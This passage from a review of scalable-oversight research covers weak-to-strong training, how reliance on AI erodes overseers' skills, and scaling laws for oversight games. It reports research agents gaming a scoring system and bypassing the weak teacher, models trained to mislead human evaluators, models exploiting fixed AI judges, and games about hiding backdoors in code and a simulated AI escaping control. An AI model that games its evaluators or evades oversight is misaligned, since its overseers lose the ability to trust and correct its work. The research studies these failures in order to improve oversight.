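The chess results were stranger, because the teacher's filtered moves trained the student better than the moves listed as correct. The teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 6.9% of the puzzles. A student more than twenty times its size reached 44.1% with the filtered moves and 39.9% with the listed ones. The filter had picked easier puzzles, and a chess program rated many of the teacher's "wrong" moves above the listed ones. But the student still reached 43.6% when trained on the listed moves for the same puzzles, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Adding intermediate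 models between the teacher and the student, each training the next, raised the score to 48.2%. Without the filter, the same chain reached only 39.1%, so bootstrapping seems to work much better when each teacher passes on fewer mistakes.

The filter is like the shop owner's record of the subjects on which she tends to be right. It doesn't improve the teacher's answers, but the teacher and the filter together are more reliable than the teacher alone. A filter built on one set of quiz questions also worked on another, but it did much worse when the type of task changed, for example from quizzes to chess. Building the filter also requires some correct answers to start from.

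### Training a weak critic

A weak model can also learn to find faults in a stronger model's work. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Coder to criticise programs. In the first stage, they had the model write criticisms using the results of running each program on test cases, then trained it to write the same criticisms without seeing the results. In the second stage, they rewarded it whenever a programmer model used its criticism to produce a program that passed the tests.

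| | Judging whether programs work (macro-F1) | Programs that pass after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.2 | 8.4% |
| After the first stage | 68.6 | 8.4% |
| After the second stage | 69.1 | 11.8% |

In the first stage, the critic learned which programs had failed and became a better judge, but this didn't help the programmer. In the second stage, its criticisms became much more useful, although its judgment hardly improved. The programmer in the table was another copy of Qwen2.5-Coder. When the stronger GPT-4o wrote the programs, repeated criticism and revision raised the number that passed by 23.5% in relative terms.

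In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to assess answers to school mathematics problems, using three rewards that depended only on whether the critic's advice worked. Each critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other. Two of the rewards produced critics that asked for changes too rarely and left many wrong answers alone. The third produced a critic that asked for changes too often, which corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled right ones. In the terms used for human overseers, the catch rate and the false override rate rose or fell together.

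Xi and colleagues fixed this by first rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts, then adding the reward for useful advice. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9.0% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.7% on others.

Of all the weak-to-strong research, these two studies come closest to showing an overseer that improves with practice. Both critics received correct verdicts on thousands of attempts, which human overseers of advanced AI often lack. In Xi's study, the critic was also no weaker than the model it criticised.

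### Weak critics over several rounds

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (June 2026), Jin, Li and colleagues used weak critics to train strong models repeatedly. They reason that a critic who can't solve a problem may still notice that an answer has skipped a condition or should consider a special case.

The first test involved no training. The strong model, Phi-4, wrote an answer, a much smaller model from the same family commented on it, and Phi-4 revised it. Phi-4's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on the hardest GPQA science questions.

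Part of the gain on IFEval may have come from the chance to revise, regardless of what the critic wrote. With 16 attempts at each task, Phi-4 succeeded at least once on 77.8% of tasks without the critic and on 90.8% with the critic's comments. The figure was still 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused a comment that had led Phi-4 to spoil a right answer. The quality of the comments mattered more on GPQA, where these harmful comments made Phi-4 score slightly lower than it did without a critic.

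For training, the strong model answered each question eight times, the weak model commented on every answer, and the strong model revised its answers. The researchers kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model to answer without the comment as it would have after reading it. In the next round, the updated strong model produced new answers for the weak model to comment on.

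Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.1% during the first of two rounds, fell to 64.8% early in the second, and ended at 68.7%. This improvement in following instructions is fairly convincing. The science experiment used a smaller pair of models, with 129 questions for training and 121 for testing. The score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% in the sixth of ten rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the last. The peak is a gain of only about five questions, and the researchers identified it using scores on the same questions they report, so the science result could easily be noise.

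The critic didn't change from round to round. The filtering also used correct answers to select comments, so the critic didn't have to identify its good ones. If a company had no correct answers, its strong model would learn from the bad comments too.

### AI agents that searched for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to raise the PGR on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

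The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works in general. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test answers guided their search. Some exploited this directly, for example by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On other tasks, agents ignored the weak teacher and ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or picked the most common answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they caught such behavior.

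Results on tasks that the agents hadn't used are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which is still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's abilities before training, which were much weaker for code.

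The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 apparently hasn't been tested on a model that large, so this failure is little evidence of how it would perform. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't draw out enough of Sonnet 4's existing knowledge.

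Several of the agents' methods need very little from the weak model. One that scored 0.93 searches the strong model's internal activity, without using labels, for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. It then uses the weak model's labels to decide which side of the pattern means "better", and afterwards to choose which examples to train on. Labels that are right somewhat more often than not are enough to decide which side is better.

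So the PGR rose from 0.23 to 0.97 without the weak model getting any better at catching the strong model's mistakes. The teachers in the 2023 experiment and the critics in Jin's didn't get better at this either. A person in the teacher's place would have a much better model but would still need correct answers from somewhere else to find out where it was wrong.

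## How relying on AI weakens the skill of checking it

A person's skill at checking an AI can change over time, while a weak model's skill at judging a stronger one stays the same unless someone retrains it. A shop owner might spend months learning to spot a chatbot's mistakes about contracts, then lose the skill because the chatbot is nearly always right and she has stopped looking for mistakes.

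### Why checking a reliable AI seems like a waste

Suppose a chatbot user takes five minutes to check an answer and always catches an error. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, she finds an error every 12.5 minutes of checking, on average. At 90%, finding one takes 50 minutes, and at 99% it takes more than eight hours. Unless a wrong answer would make her lose more than a day's work, it seems sensible to stop checking. But checking was also how she practiced finding errors, and she is unlikely to consider that when deciding whether to check another answer.

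Regular users of AI describe making this decision. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 of them for *Looks Fine to Me*. One checked the AI's work at first, concluded that it was doing a good job, and then became "mindless". Another said their coding skills were "getting rusty". A third started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, people still have to step in when it fails, but they no longer get the experience they would need to do so. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that "Oversight degrades the overseer". It argues that people are least prepared for rare events that demand deep familiarity with the work, which is where oversight matters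 most.

If an overseer misses an error after months with a reliable AI, she may have stopped paying attention, or she may have lost the skill to spot it. A warning could fix inattention immediately, but lost skill would take retraining. We could find out which it is by telling her that some of the answers are wrong, giving her plenty of time, and seeing whether she catches as many errors as she used to. None of the studies below runs quite this test, so their results often fit both explanations.

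### Trattner's theory of checking and forgetting

In October 2026, Trattner published Verification Learning Theory, a proposed explanation of how a reliable AI could leave people worse at judging for themselves. Trattner has simulated the theory on a computer but hasn't tested it on people.

The theory concerns people who practise judging claims with an AI's verdict in front of them, then read a correct explanation from another source after each claim. It holds that they learn mainly from checking claims themselves, which means trying to apply the relevant rule to the evidence. Trying counts as checking even if the person gets the answer wrong, but copying a right answer from the AI doesn't.

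How often people check depends on how reliable the AI seems to them. In the theory, they update this impression as Biswas's participants should have done, by a weighted average:

perceived reliability = (*k* × *r*₀ + *m*) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *r*₀ is the reliability they have heard about, *k* is the weight they give it, and *m* of the *n* verdicts so far were correct. Suppose the shop owner hears that a chatbot is right 80% of the time and gives this as much weight as ten verdicts. If its next 40 verdicts are all correct, her estimate rises to (10 × 0.8 + 40) / (10 + 40), or 0.96. She first expected one error in five verdicts and now expects one in 25, so she checks less often. If eight of the 40 had been wrong, her estimate would have stayed at 0.8.

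Each time an overseer checks the AI's work, she strengthens her memory of the rule, but that memory fades over time. Reading the explanation without checking strengthens it only a small fraction as much. If the AI is always right, she checks less often, so months later her judgment without the AI is worse.

Trattner simulated people who practised on 24 claims over three weeks and then judged new claims 90 days later without the AI. The table's last column compares their accuracy with that of people in the first row.

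| How they practised | Claims they checked | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was always right, and they knew it | 16% | – |
| They heard that the AI sometimes erred, but it never did | 40% | +2.4 points |
| They heard that the AI sometimes erred, and it did | 57% | +3.6 points |
| The AI was always right, but the task forced them to check | 100% | +5.8 points |

The order of the rows follows from the theory's assumptions, so the simulation is not evidence that people learn this way. The size of the gains also depended heavily on the values Trattner chose for the unknown quantities.

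The theory's most distinctive prediction is that checking improves people's later judgment regardless of why they checked. Suppose people are falsely told that an AI makes mistakes. If they could otherwise copy its verdicts, the warning should make them check more and therefore judge better months later. The warning should make no difference if the task already forces everyone to check.

Two results would count against the theory. If people believed the warning but judged no better later, doubting an AI wouldn't be enough to teach them anything. If the warning helped even people who had to check the AI's answers anyway, doubt would have to do more than prompt checks, perhaps by making people read the explanations more closely.

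The second result would be hard to detect. Trattner calculates that an experiment needs about 530 people in each group to show that any difference is smaller than two percentage points. But if doubt doubled how much people learned from each check, the simulated difference would be only 0.9 points. An experiment of that size could therefore find no meaningful difference even if the theory were wrong about this.

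The theory also doesn't cover everyday work in which nobody points out the AI's errors, or what happens to skills that people already have. Both matter a lot for oversight, and both come up in the best-known study of skill loss.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but they didn't use it every day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how the doctors performed without it.

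In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

But the study was observational, and a lot else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with the AI on. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long the doctors inspected the bowel,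 which could significantly affect the results. The fall remained after Budzyń's team adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for factors they hadn't measured, such as inspection time.

The results with the AI on also give reason to suspect that something other than the doctors' skill changed. With its help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below the rate before the AI was introduced, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. In randomised trials, this kind of AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points on average. Perhaps the doctors' own detection had worsened so much that the AI couldn't make up for it, but a change in patients or pace could also have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

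*Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed the medical literature and found direct evidence of skill loss only in Budzyń's study. A larger Norwegian trial found no such evidence (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

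| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before, but this doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. For the less experienced doctors, about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The order of the phases also was not randomised.

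Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors in Budzyń's study were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The effect might therefore disappear once doctors stop using the AI. If so, the Polish doctors may still have been able to see adenomas but looked less carefully because they were used to having help.

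If the AI did cause the Polish decline, having doctors do some of their work without it looks less promising as a remedy. These doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the AI, and their detection rate fell anyway.

### Learning with the answers at hand

Randomised experiments can show more clearly whether AI weakens skills, but most study people learning something new rather than losing a skill they had. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it (p = 0.010) and were not significantly faster at the original work. Those who left the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to use it that way, so they may have been less interested in learning from the start.

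Other experiments have found opposite average effects on later unaided performance, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Across several trials with 1,222 people in total, Liu and colleagues found that AI helped while people were using it but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In a supervised experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of this gain remained a week later.

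How people used the AI may explain the disagreement. In Liu's trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the people who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had the AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons are observational even though the experiments were randomised.

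These experiments matter for oversight because a developer who never learned how a library works will find it harder to check AI-written code that uses it. However, none of them measured how often people catch an AI's mistakes.

### A month of judging news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the skill of an overseer. Participants had to tell real news items from fake ones, each a headline with an image. In each of three sessions over four weeks, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so participants had little chance to see it make a mistake while they practised.

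The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items, right after using it, fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last (p < 0.001). Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where the trend implies accuracy fell by about 26 points. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, since more trust alone should also have led them to accept more of the real items.

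It is less clear that they had a lasting loss of skill. When tested at the start of a session, before talking to the chatbot that day, they were only 6.8 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, and the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues think short-term dependence or tiredness after using the chatbot accounts for at least part of the larger decline.

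The study also had no comparison group. People who judged news for a month without a chatbot might have got worse too, because they were bored or tired. The final analysis included only 67 of the original 105 participants, since the rest dropped out or failed attention checks. The result fits Trattner's theory but can't confirm it, especially as the participants never received the independent explanations that the theory assumes.

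### Doctors who didn't notice the AI failing

A randomised study tested whether overseers who have stopped checking an AI start again when it gets worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026; summarised by Neely, 2026, in *A human in the loop is not a control*). In the study, 48 doctors classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

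The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% at the start to about 58% in the last block. At the start, they would have done better by accepting every answer from the AI. In the last block, all of the AI's answers were wrong, so the doctors caught about 58% of its errors. Only 12.5% of them said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

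By a rough calculation, a doctor who formed her own opinion on each case would have found the change hard to miss. Suppose there are two possible answers, and she is right 80% of the time when working alone, with mistakes unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI on 26% of cases when it is right 90% of the time, and on 80% when it is always wrong. The real task may have been less clear, because the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the last block.

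This trial doesn't show that the doctors lost any skill. They may have paid too little attention to notice that the AI had become less reliable, or found the last cases too hard to judge. Because the AI's reliability only declined during the trial, tiredness could also have contributed to the doctors' falling accuracy.

Dissanayake's team found a clearer sign of misplaced attention in a controlled study of 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants readily found the fault when the agent's code visibly failed, but in everyday work an AI's mistakes rarely come with an error message. When a faulty program passed the available checks, participants often missed the fault and remained confident. Some did only generic checks that couldn't have revealed it, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

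### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people stop thinking once they see the AI's answer, one remedy is to make them commit to their own answer first. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Trattner cites, found that this reduced overreliance. Answering first also gives overseers some practice, because they have to do the task themselves every time.

In the heart-sound trial, however, judging first didn't help. Doctors who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer scored 52% in the final block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few doctors, the difference could be due to chance. But judging first does have a weakness when the AI is unreliable. If there are two possible answers and both the doctor and the AI are wrong, their answers will match, and the doctor will become more confident in her mistake.

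People may not learn much from making a decision before they see the AI's answer. Trattner describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. People did learn when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation. Overseers may therefore build more skill when the AI explains without giving its answer than when it gives its answer after they decide.

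### Tasks that nobody can complete by copying

Trattner suggests asking people a question that the AI's verdict doesn't answer. Suppose a better chatbot correctly tells the shop owner that the wholesaler can't withdraw his offer. Instead of asking whether she agrees, a teacher could ask which of three changes would let him withdraw it: making the promise by phone, offering five hundred chairs, or promising to keep the offer open for two months. Only the phone call would, because the exception requires a signed record. She can't work this out from the verdict alone, so she has to apply the rule.

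An experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues provides some support for this. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who had practised without one. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

Making help more costly might also work, but the evidence is weaker. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles with cheap AI help, expensive AI help or none. Their reward rate, a measure of skill, rose by 1.95 with no help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is expected, but even the difference between no help and cheap help could easily be due to chance (one-sided p < 0.10).

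These remedies suit training better than daily work. A shop owner with an unrestricted chatbot could ask it about the phone call too. A company could restrict the chatbot to hints, but it probably bought it to get answers.

### Planted errors and accountability

Planted errors make checking worthwhile again. Suppose a company adds five faulty answers to every hundred from a chatbot that is right 99% of the time. The shop owner would find an error about every hour and a half of checking, instead of every eight hours. When she misses a planted error, the company can tell her. That might renew her attention, just as the invented article made Dissanayake's interviewee start checking again. Dissanayake and colleagues say they don't know how long the effect lasts.

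The company would have to remove the planted errors before anyone acted on them, and it should plant only a few. Participants in He's study practised on reviews where the AI was wrong half the time, which may be why they later followed its good advice less often. An overseer who expects too many errors will reject more right answers, which is harmful when the AI is this accurate.

Neely recommends planting errors for a different reason, to test whether human oversight works. An untested reviewer still takes the blame for the machine's mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi similarly want organisations to use people's interactions with the AI to measure how well oversight is working. Neither proposal shows that measurement would preserve skill, but a company that doesn't measure oversight might not notice that its reviewers' skill was fading.

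Making people accountable for overall accuracy may not be enough to make them check. Recchia's participants received bonuses for correct answers, but they didn't clearly beat the accuracy they would have had by always accepting the AI's answer. It would make more sense to hold overseers accountable for the planted errors they miss and the right answers they reject.

An overseer also needs enough time to check AI work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that organisations should keep people who understand AI-written work and are accountable for it, but warns that its volume could overwhelm them long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. An overseer with only 15 seconds per answer can't practise checking, even if she is accountable for the result.

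Some monitoring doesn't depend on the overseer's attention. According to Neely, the heart-sound researchers point to monitoring by organisations that watch for patterns across thousands of decisions. If doctors recorded their own answers first, a hospital could see their disagreements with the AI rising from 26% to 80%, as in the calculation above, even if no single doctor noticed. But this works only as long as the doctors can still judge heart sounds on their own, which the hospital would need to test separately with the AI switched off.

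## What happens as the overseen system grows stronger

Even if the shop owner keeps all her skill, she can fall behind because the chatbot she checks keeps improving. Whether she stays useful depends on how fast she learns compared with how fast the chatbot gets better.

After practice, the overseer in the first section's example caught 60% of the chatbot's wrong answers and rejected 2% of its right ones. The chatbot was right 90% of the time, and her checking raised the score to 94.2%. Suppose the next version is right 98% of the time, and she judges its answers as well as before. Of 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong, and she corrects 12 of them. But she also rejects about 20 of the 980 right ones. The final score is 97.2%, so she would have done better to accept every answer.

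She beats the deference baseline only if her catch rate is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times her false override rate, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. Her catch rate is 30 times her false override rate.

| AI's accuracy | Ratio she needs | Accuracy with her checking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 94.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 96.1% |
| 98% | 49 | 97.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 97.6% |

The shop owner stops helping once the AI is right about 96.8% of the time. If the AI's error rate starts at 10% and its makers halve it every year, that takes about 20 months. Getting better at finding errors would not delay this much. If the AI is right 98% of the time, an overseer who caught every error but still rejected 2% of the right answers would raise accuracy only to 98.04%. To keep helping at that level, the shop owner would have to reject fewer right answers. If she caught 60% of the errors, she would need to reject less than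 1.2% of the right answers.

### Rare errors can still be worth catching

These scores weight all mistakes equally. With the 98% chatbot, she should keep checking if accepting a wrong answer costs her more than about 1.6 times as much as rejecting a right one. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs her $3,000 in lost business and rejecting a right one costs $200. Over 1,000 answers, she saves $36,000 by catching 12 errors and loses about $3,900 through false rejections. If each check takes five minutes, her net gain is about $385 an hour. Her false rejections would cost more than her catches save only if the chatbot were right more than about 99.8% of the time.

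The scores also depend on rejections being final. If she instead sends every answer she doubts to a lawyer who is always right, the lawyer reviews about 32 of the 1,000 answers, corrects 12 and confirms the rest, so the final score is 99.2%. A false alarm now leads to an unnecessary consultation but doesn't introduce an error. This works well as long as somebody can settle the doubtful cases, but there may be nobody who can do that for a system that outperforms every expert.

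Her catch rate probably won't stay at 60% either. Developers tend to fix the mistakes that people notice, so the ones that remain are harder to see. She caught 60 of the old chatbot's 100 wrong answers and missed 40. If she catches only five of the new version's 20, her catch rate has fallen to 25% even though she has forgotten nothing. But only 15 errors now get past her instead of 40. So results can be safer even when her catch rate falls, unless people start trusting the chatbot with much bigger decisions.

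### Ratings for both sides

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how overseers and their opponents change as models become more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight, then gave each model three kinds of Elo rating, the rating system used in chess.

A model's general Elo came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Its task-specific Elo came from its results in one of the games, with separate ratings for playing the overseer and playing the overseen system. If the task ratings are *E*ₒ for the overseer and *E*ₛ for the system, the overseer's chance of winning is:

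chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ₒ)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system has an even chance of winning. Only the difference between their ratings matters, so an overseer who gains 100 points is no better off if the system also gains 100.

Engels and colleagues propose that task Elo depends on general Elo in three stages. The curve is flat at first, because a slight improvement doesn't help a model that is too weak to understand the game. It then rises in a straight line and flattens again when players can't get any better at the game. They tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns to count on by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. The strongest models found the best strategy, and further capability didn't improve their results.

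The slope of the rising part is the number of task points a side gains for each general point. If the overseer's slope is 2 and the system's is 1, and both gain 100 general points, the overseer gains 100 task points relative to the system. If the slopes are reversed, it loses 100. Oversight could therefore improve on one task and deteriorate on another even if the general gap between overseer and system stays the same.

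| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's rating as models improve | System's rating as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | Rises slowly | Rises faster |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Rises | Mostly flat |

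The overseer's curve was steeper in three of the four games, which is encouraging. The debate result agrees with Khan's finding that more persuasive debaters didn't make judges less accurate, though neither side's rating changed much on one of the four sets of debate questions. Backdoor Code is the worrying case, but less so than the slopes suggest, because although stronger models wrote more flaws that worked, those flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer than those from weaker models.

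### Chains of overseers

A developer could also divide a large gap into steps. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the system people are worried about. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether splitting oversight into a chain of smaller steps helps depends on which side has the advantage when the models have equal general ability. Suppose both slopes are 1, so each point of general ability adds one task point for either side, and the gap in general ability is 400 points. If neither side has an advantage, a single overseer wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed only 6% of the time. But if the overseer starts with an advantage of 400 task points, a single step succeeds 50% of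 the time and a two-step chain 58%. Adding a third step lowers that to 56%.

Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured and the best number of steps for each game to estimate how often such a chain would succeed across a general gap of 400 points. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In a blog post about the paper, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers add that success quickly falls towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in Debate, where guessing sets a floor of 50%.

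Wargames shows that an overseer can gain more from general ability than the system does and still be likely to lose. A single overseer can't do better than the best chain, so its chance of success was at most 9.4%, which means it was nearly 400 task points behind. The system's rating hardly depended on its general ability, so most of that deficit would have remained even if the two had been equally capable. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should look for oversight tasks in which the overseer both starts ahead and gains more from being smarter.

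The exact percentages are not very reliable. The 14 models date from early 2025 or before, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which style of answer people like. The researchers told models to play the adversary, and a system trained to be adversarial may act differently. The calculation for chains also assumes that the steps are independent and that each model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has succeeded. If one undetected failure makes the next more likely, the real chances differ from the calculated ones.

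### What practice is worth in this race

Engels and colleagues compared different models, none of which practised. In the study's terms, practice would raise an overseer's task rating without changing her general rating.

Suppose, with invented gains, that an overseer is 400 task points behind the system, which gives her a 9% chance of winning. Practice worth 100 points raises her chance to 15%. If the next version of the system is 100 points better at the task, her chance falls back to 9%, and she needs another 100 points to return to 15%. To reach an even chance, she would need to gain 400 points while the system did not improve.

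How soon the system cancels her gain depends on its slope. If it gains half a task point for every general point, it has to improve by 200 general points to cancel her gain. If its curve is flat, as it was for the debaters, it never does. Practice therefore helps most on tasks where a more capable system isn't much harder to oversee, and a company could look for such tasks before spending on training people.

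No study has measured the effect of practice in Elo points, but we can roughly convert catch rates to Elo by treating each wrong answer as a game that the overseer wins by catching it. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found 29% of the major errors in their first test paper and 33% in their third, a gain of about 40 points. This ignores any change in how often they objected to things that were fine. The shop owner's imaginary improvement from 40% to 60% would be a gain of about 140 points.

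### Training against an evaluator that doesn't change

Training can make a model's errors harder to spot even when it doesn't make the model more capable. When an evaluator scores the model's answers during training, wrong answers that it recognises as wrong get a low reward and become rarer, while wrong answers that it accepts get as much reward as right ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours the accepted wrong answers over right ones that get the same reward. If the evaluator never improves, the model's remaining mistakes are increasingly ones the evaluator can't spot.

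In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an early experiment with people, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using automatic rewards that imitated human approval. They then asked people to judge the models' work from before and after the training. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

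| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers people approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitating earlier judges | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, imitating users' preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more answers overall, but the models hardly became more accurate. The evaluators worked at least as hard as before. They used all their time on the reading questions both before and after, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. By the rough conversion above, they lost about 135 to 170 Elo points, several times what the *BMJ* reviewers gained.

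However, it is doubtful that ordinary training would have the same effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the model being trained saw only the beginning of each story. In about 87% of cases, that wasn't enough to answer the question. The model that gave the reward didn't see the story at all, so it could reward only how convincing an answer sounded.

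Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. Wen's team told them that it had deliberately limited the reward model's view, to reflect evaluators with limited information. On that reading, the experiment shows what happens when a system can't find the right answer and its evaluator can't recognise it. The overseer of a much stronger system could well face this situation, but it doesn't describe most training in 2024.

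### Later evidence with AI judges

More recent experiments with AI judges found a similar effect. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics. Their only reward came from a fixed judge that read each solution without seeing the correct answer. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge, but the judge accepted a larger share of answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded the acceptance rate.

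The table shows four of the judges with the smaller model, which solved 33% of the new problems before this training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Late in training | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

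The best of these judges accepted a solution that contained a simple addition error. The larger of the two trained models had correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but it gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Rewards based on the correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge was the reason that model had not improved. The smaller model didn't clearly improve even with these rewards.

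Nearly all of Wang's judges were larger than the models they judged, but being stronger didn't protect them from being exploited. Wang also asked whether the judge's own quality or its lead over the model determines how quickly the model learns to exploit it. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the bigger lead was exploited sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. Both times it was also the worse judge at the start, which may be why, but twelve pairings are too few to settle the question. If a judge's own quality matters more than its lead, practice could help, because an overseer could become harder to fool without first closing the gap in general ability. But only one judge was smaller than its model, and it was about as good at the problems as the model was, so the experiment provides little evidence about overseers who are far behind.

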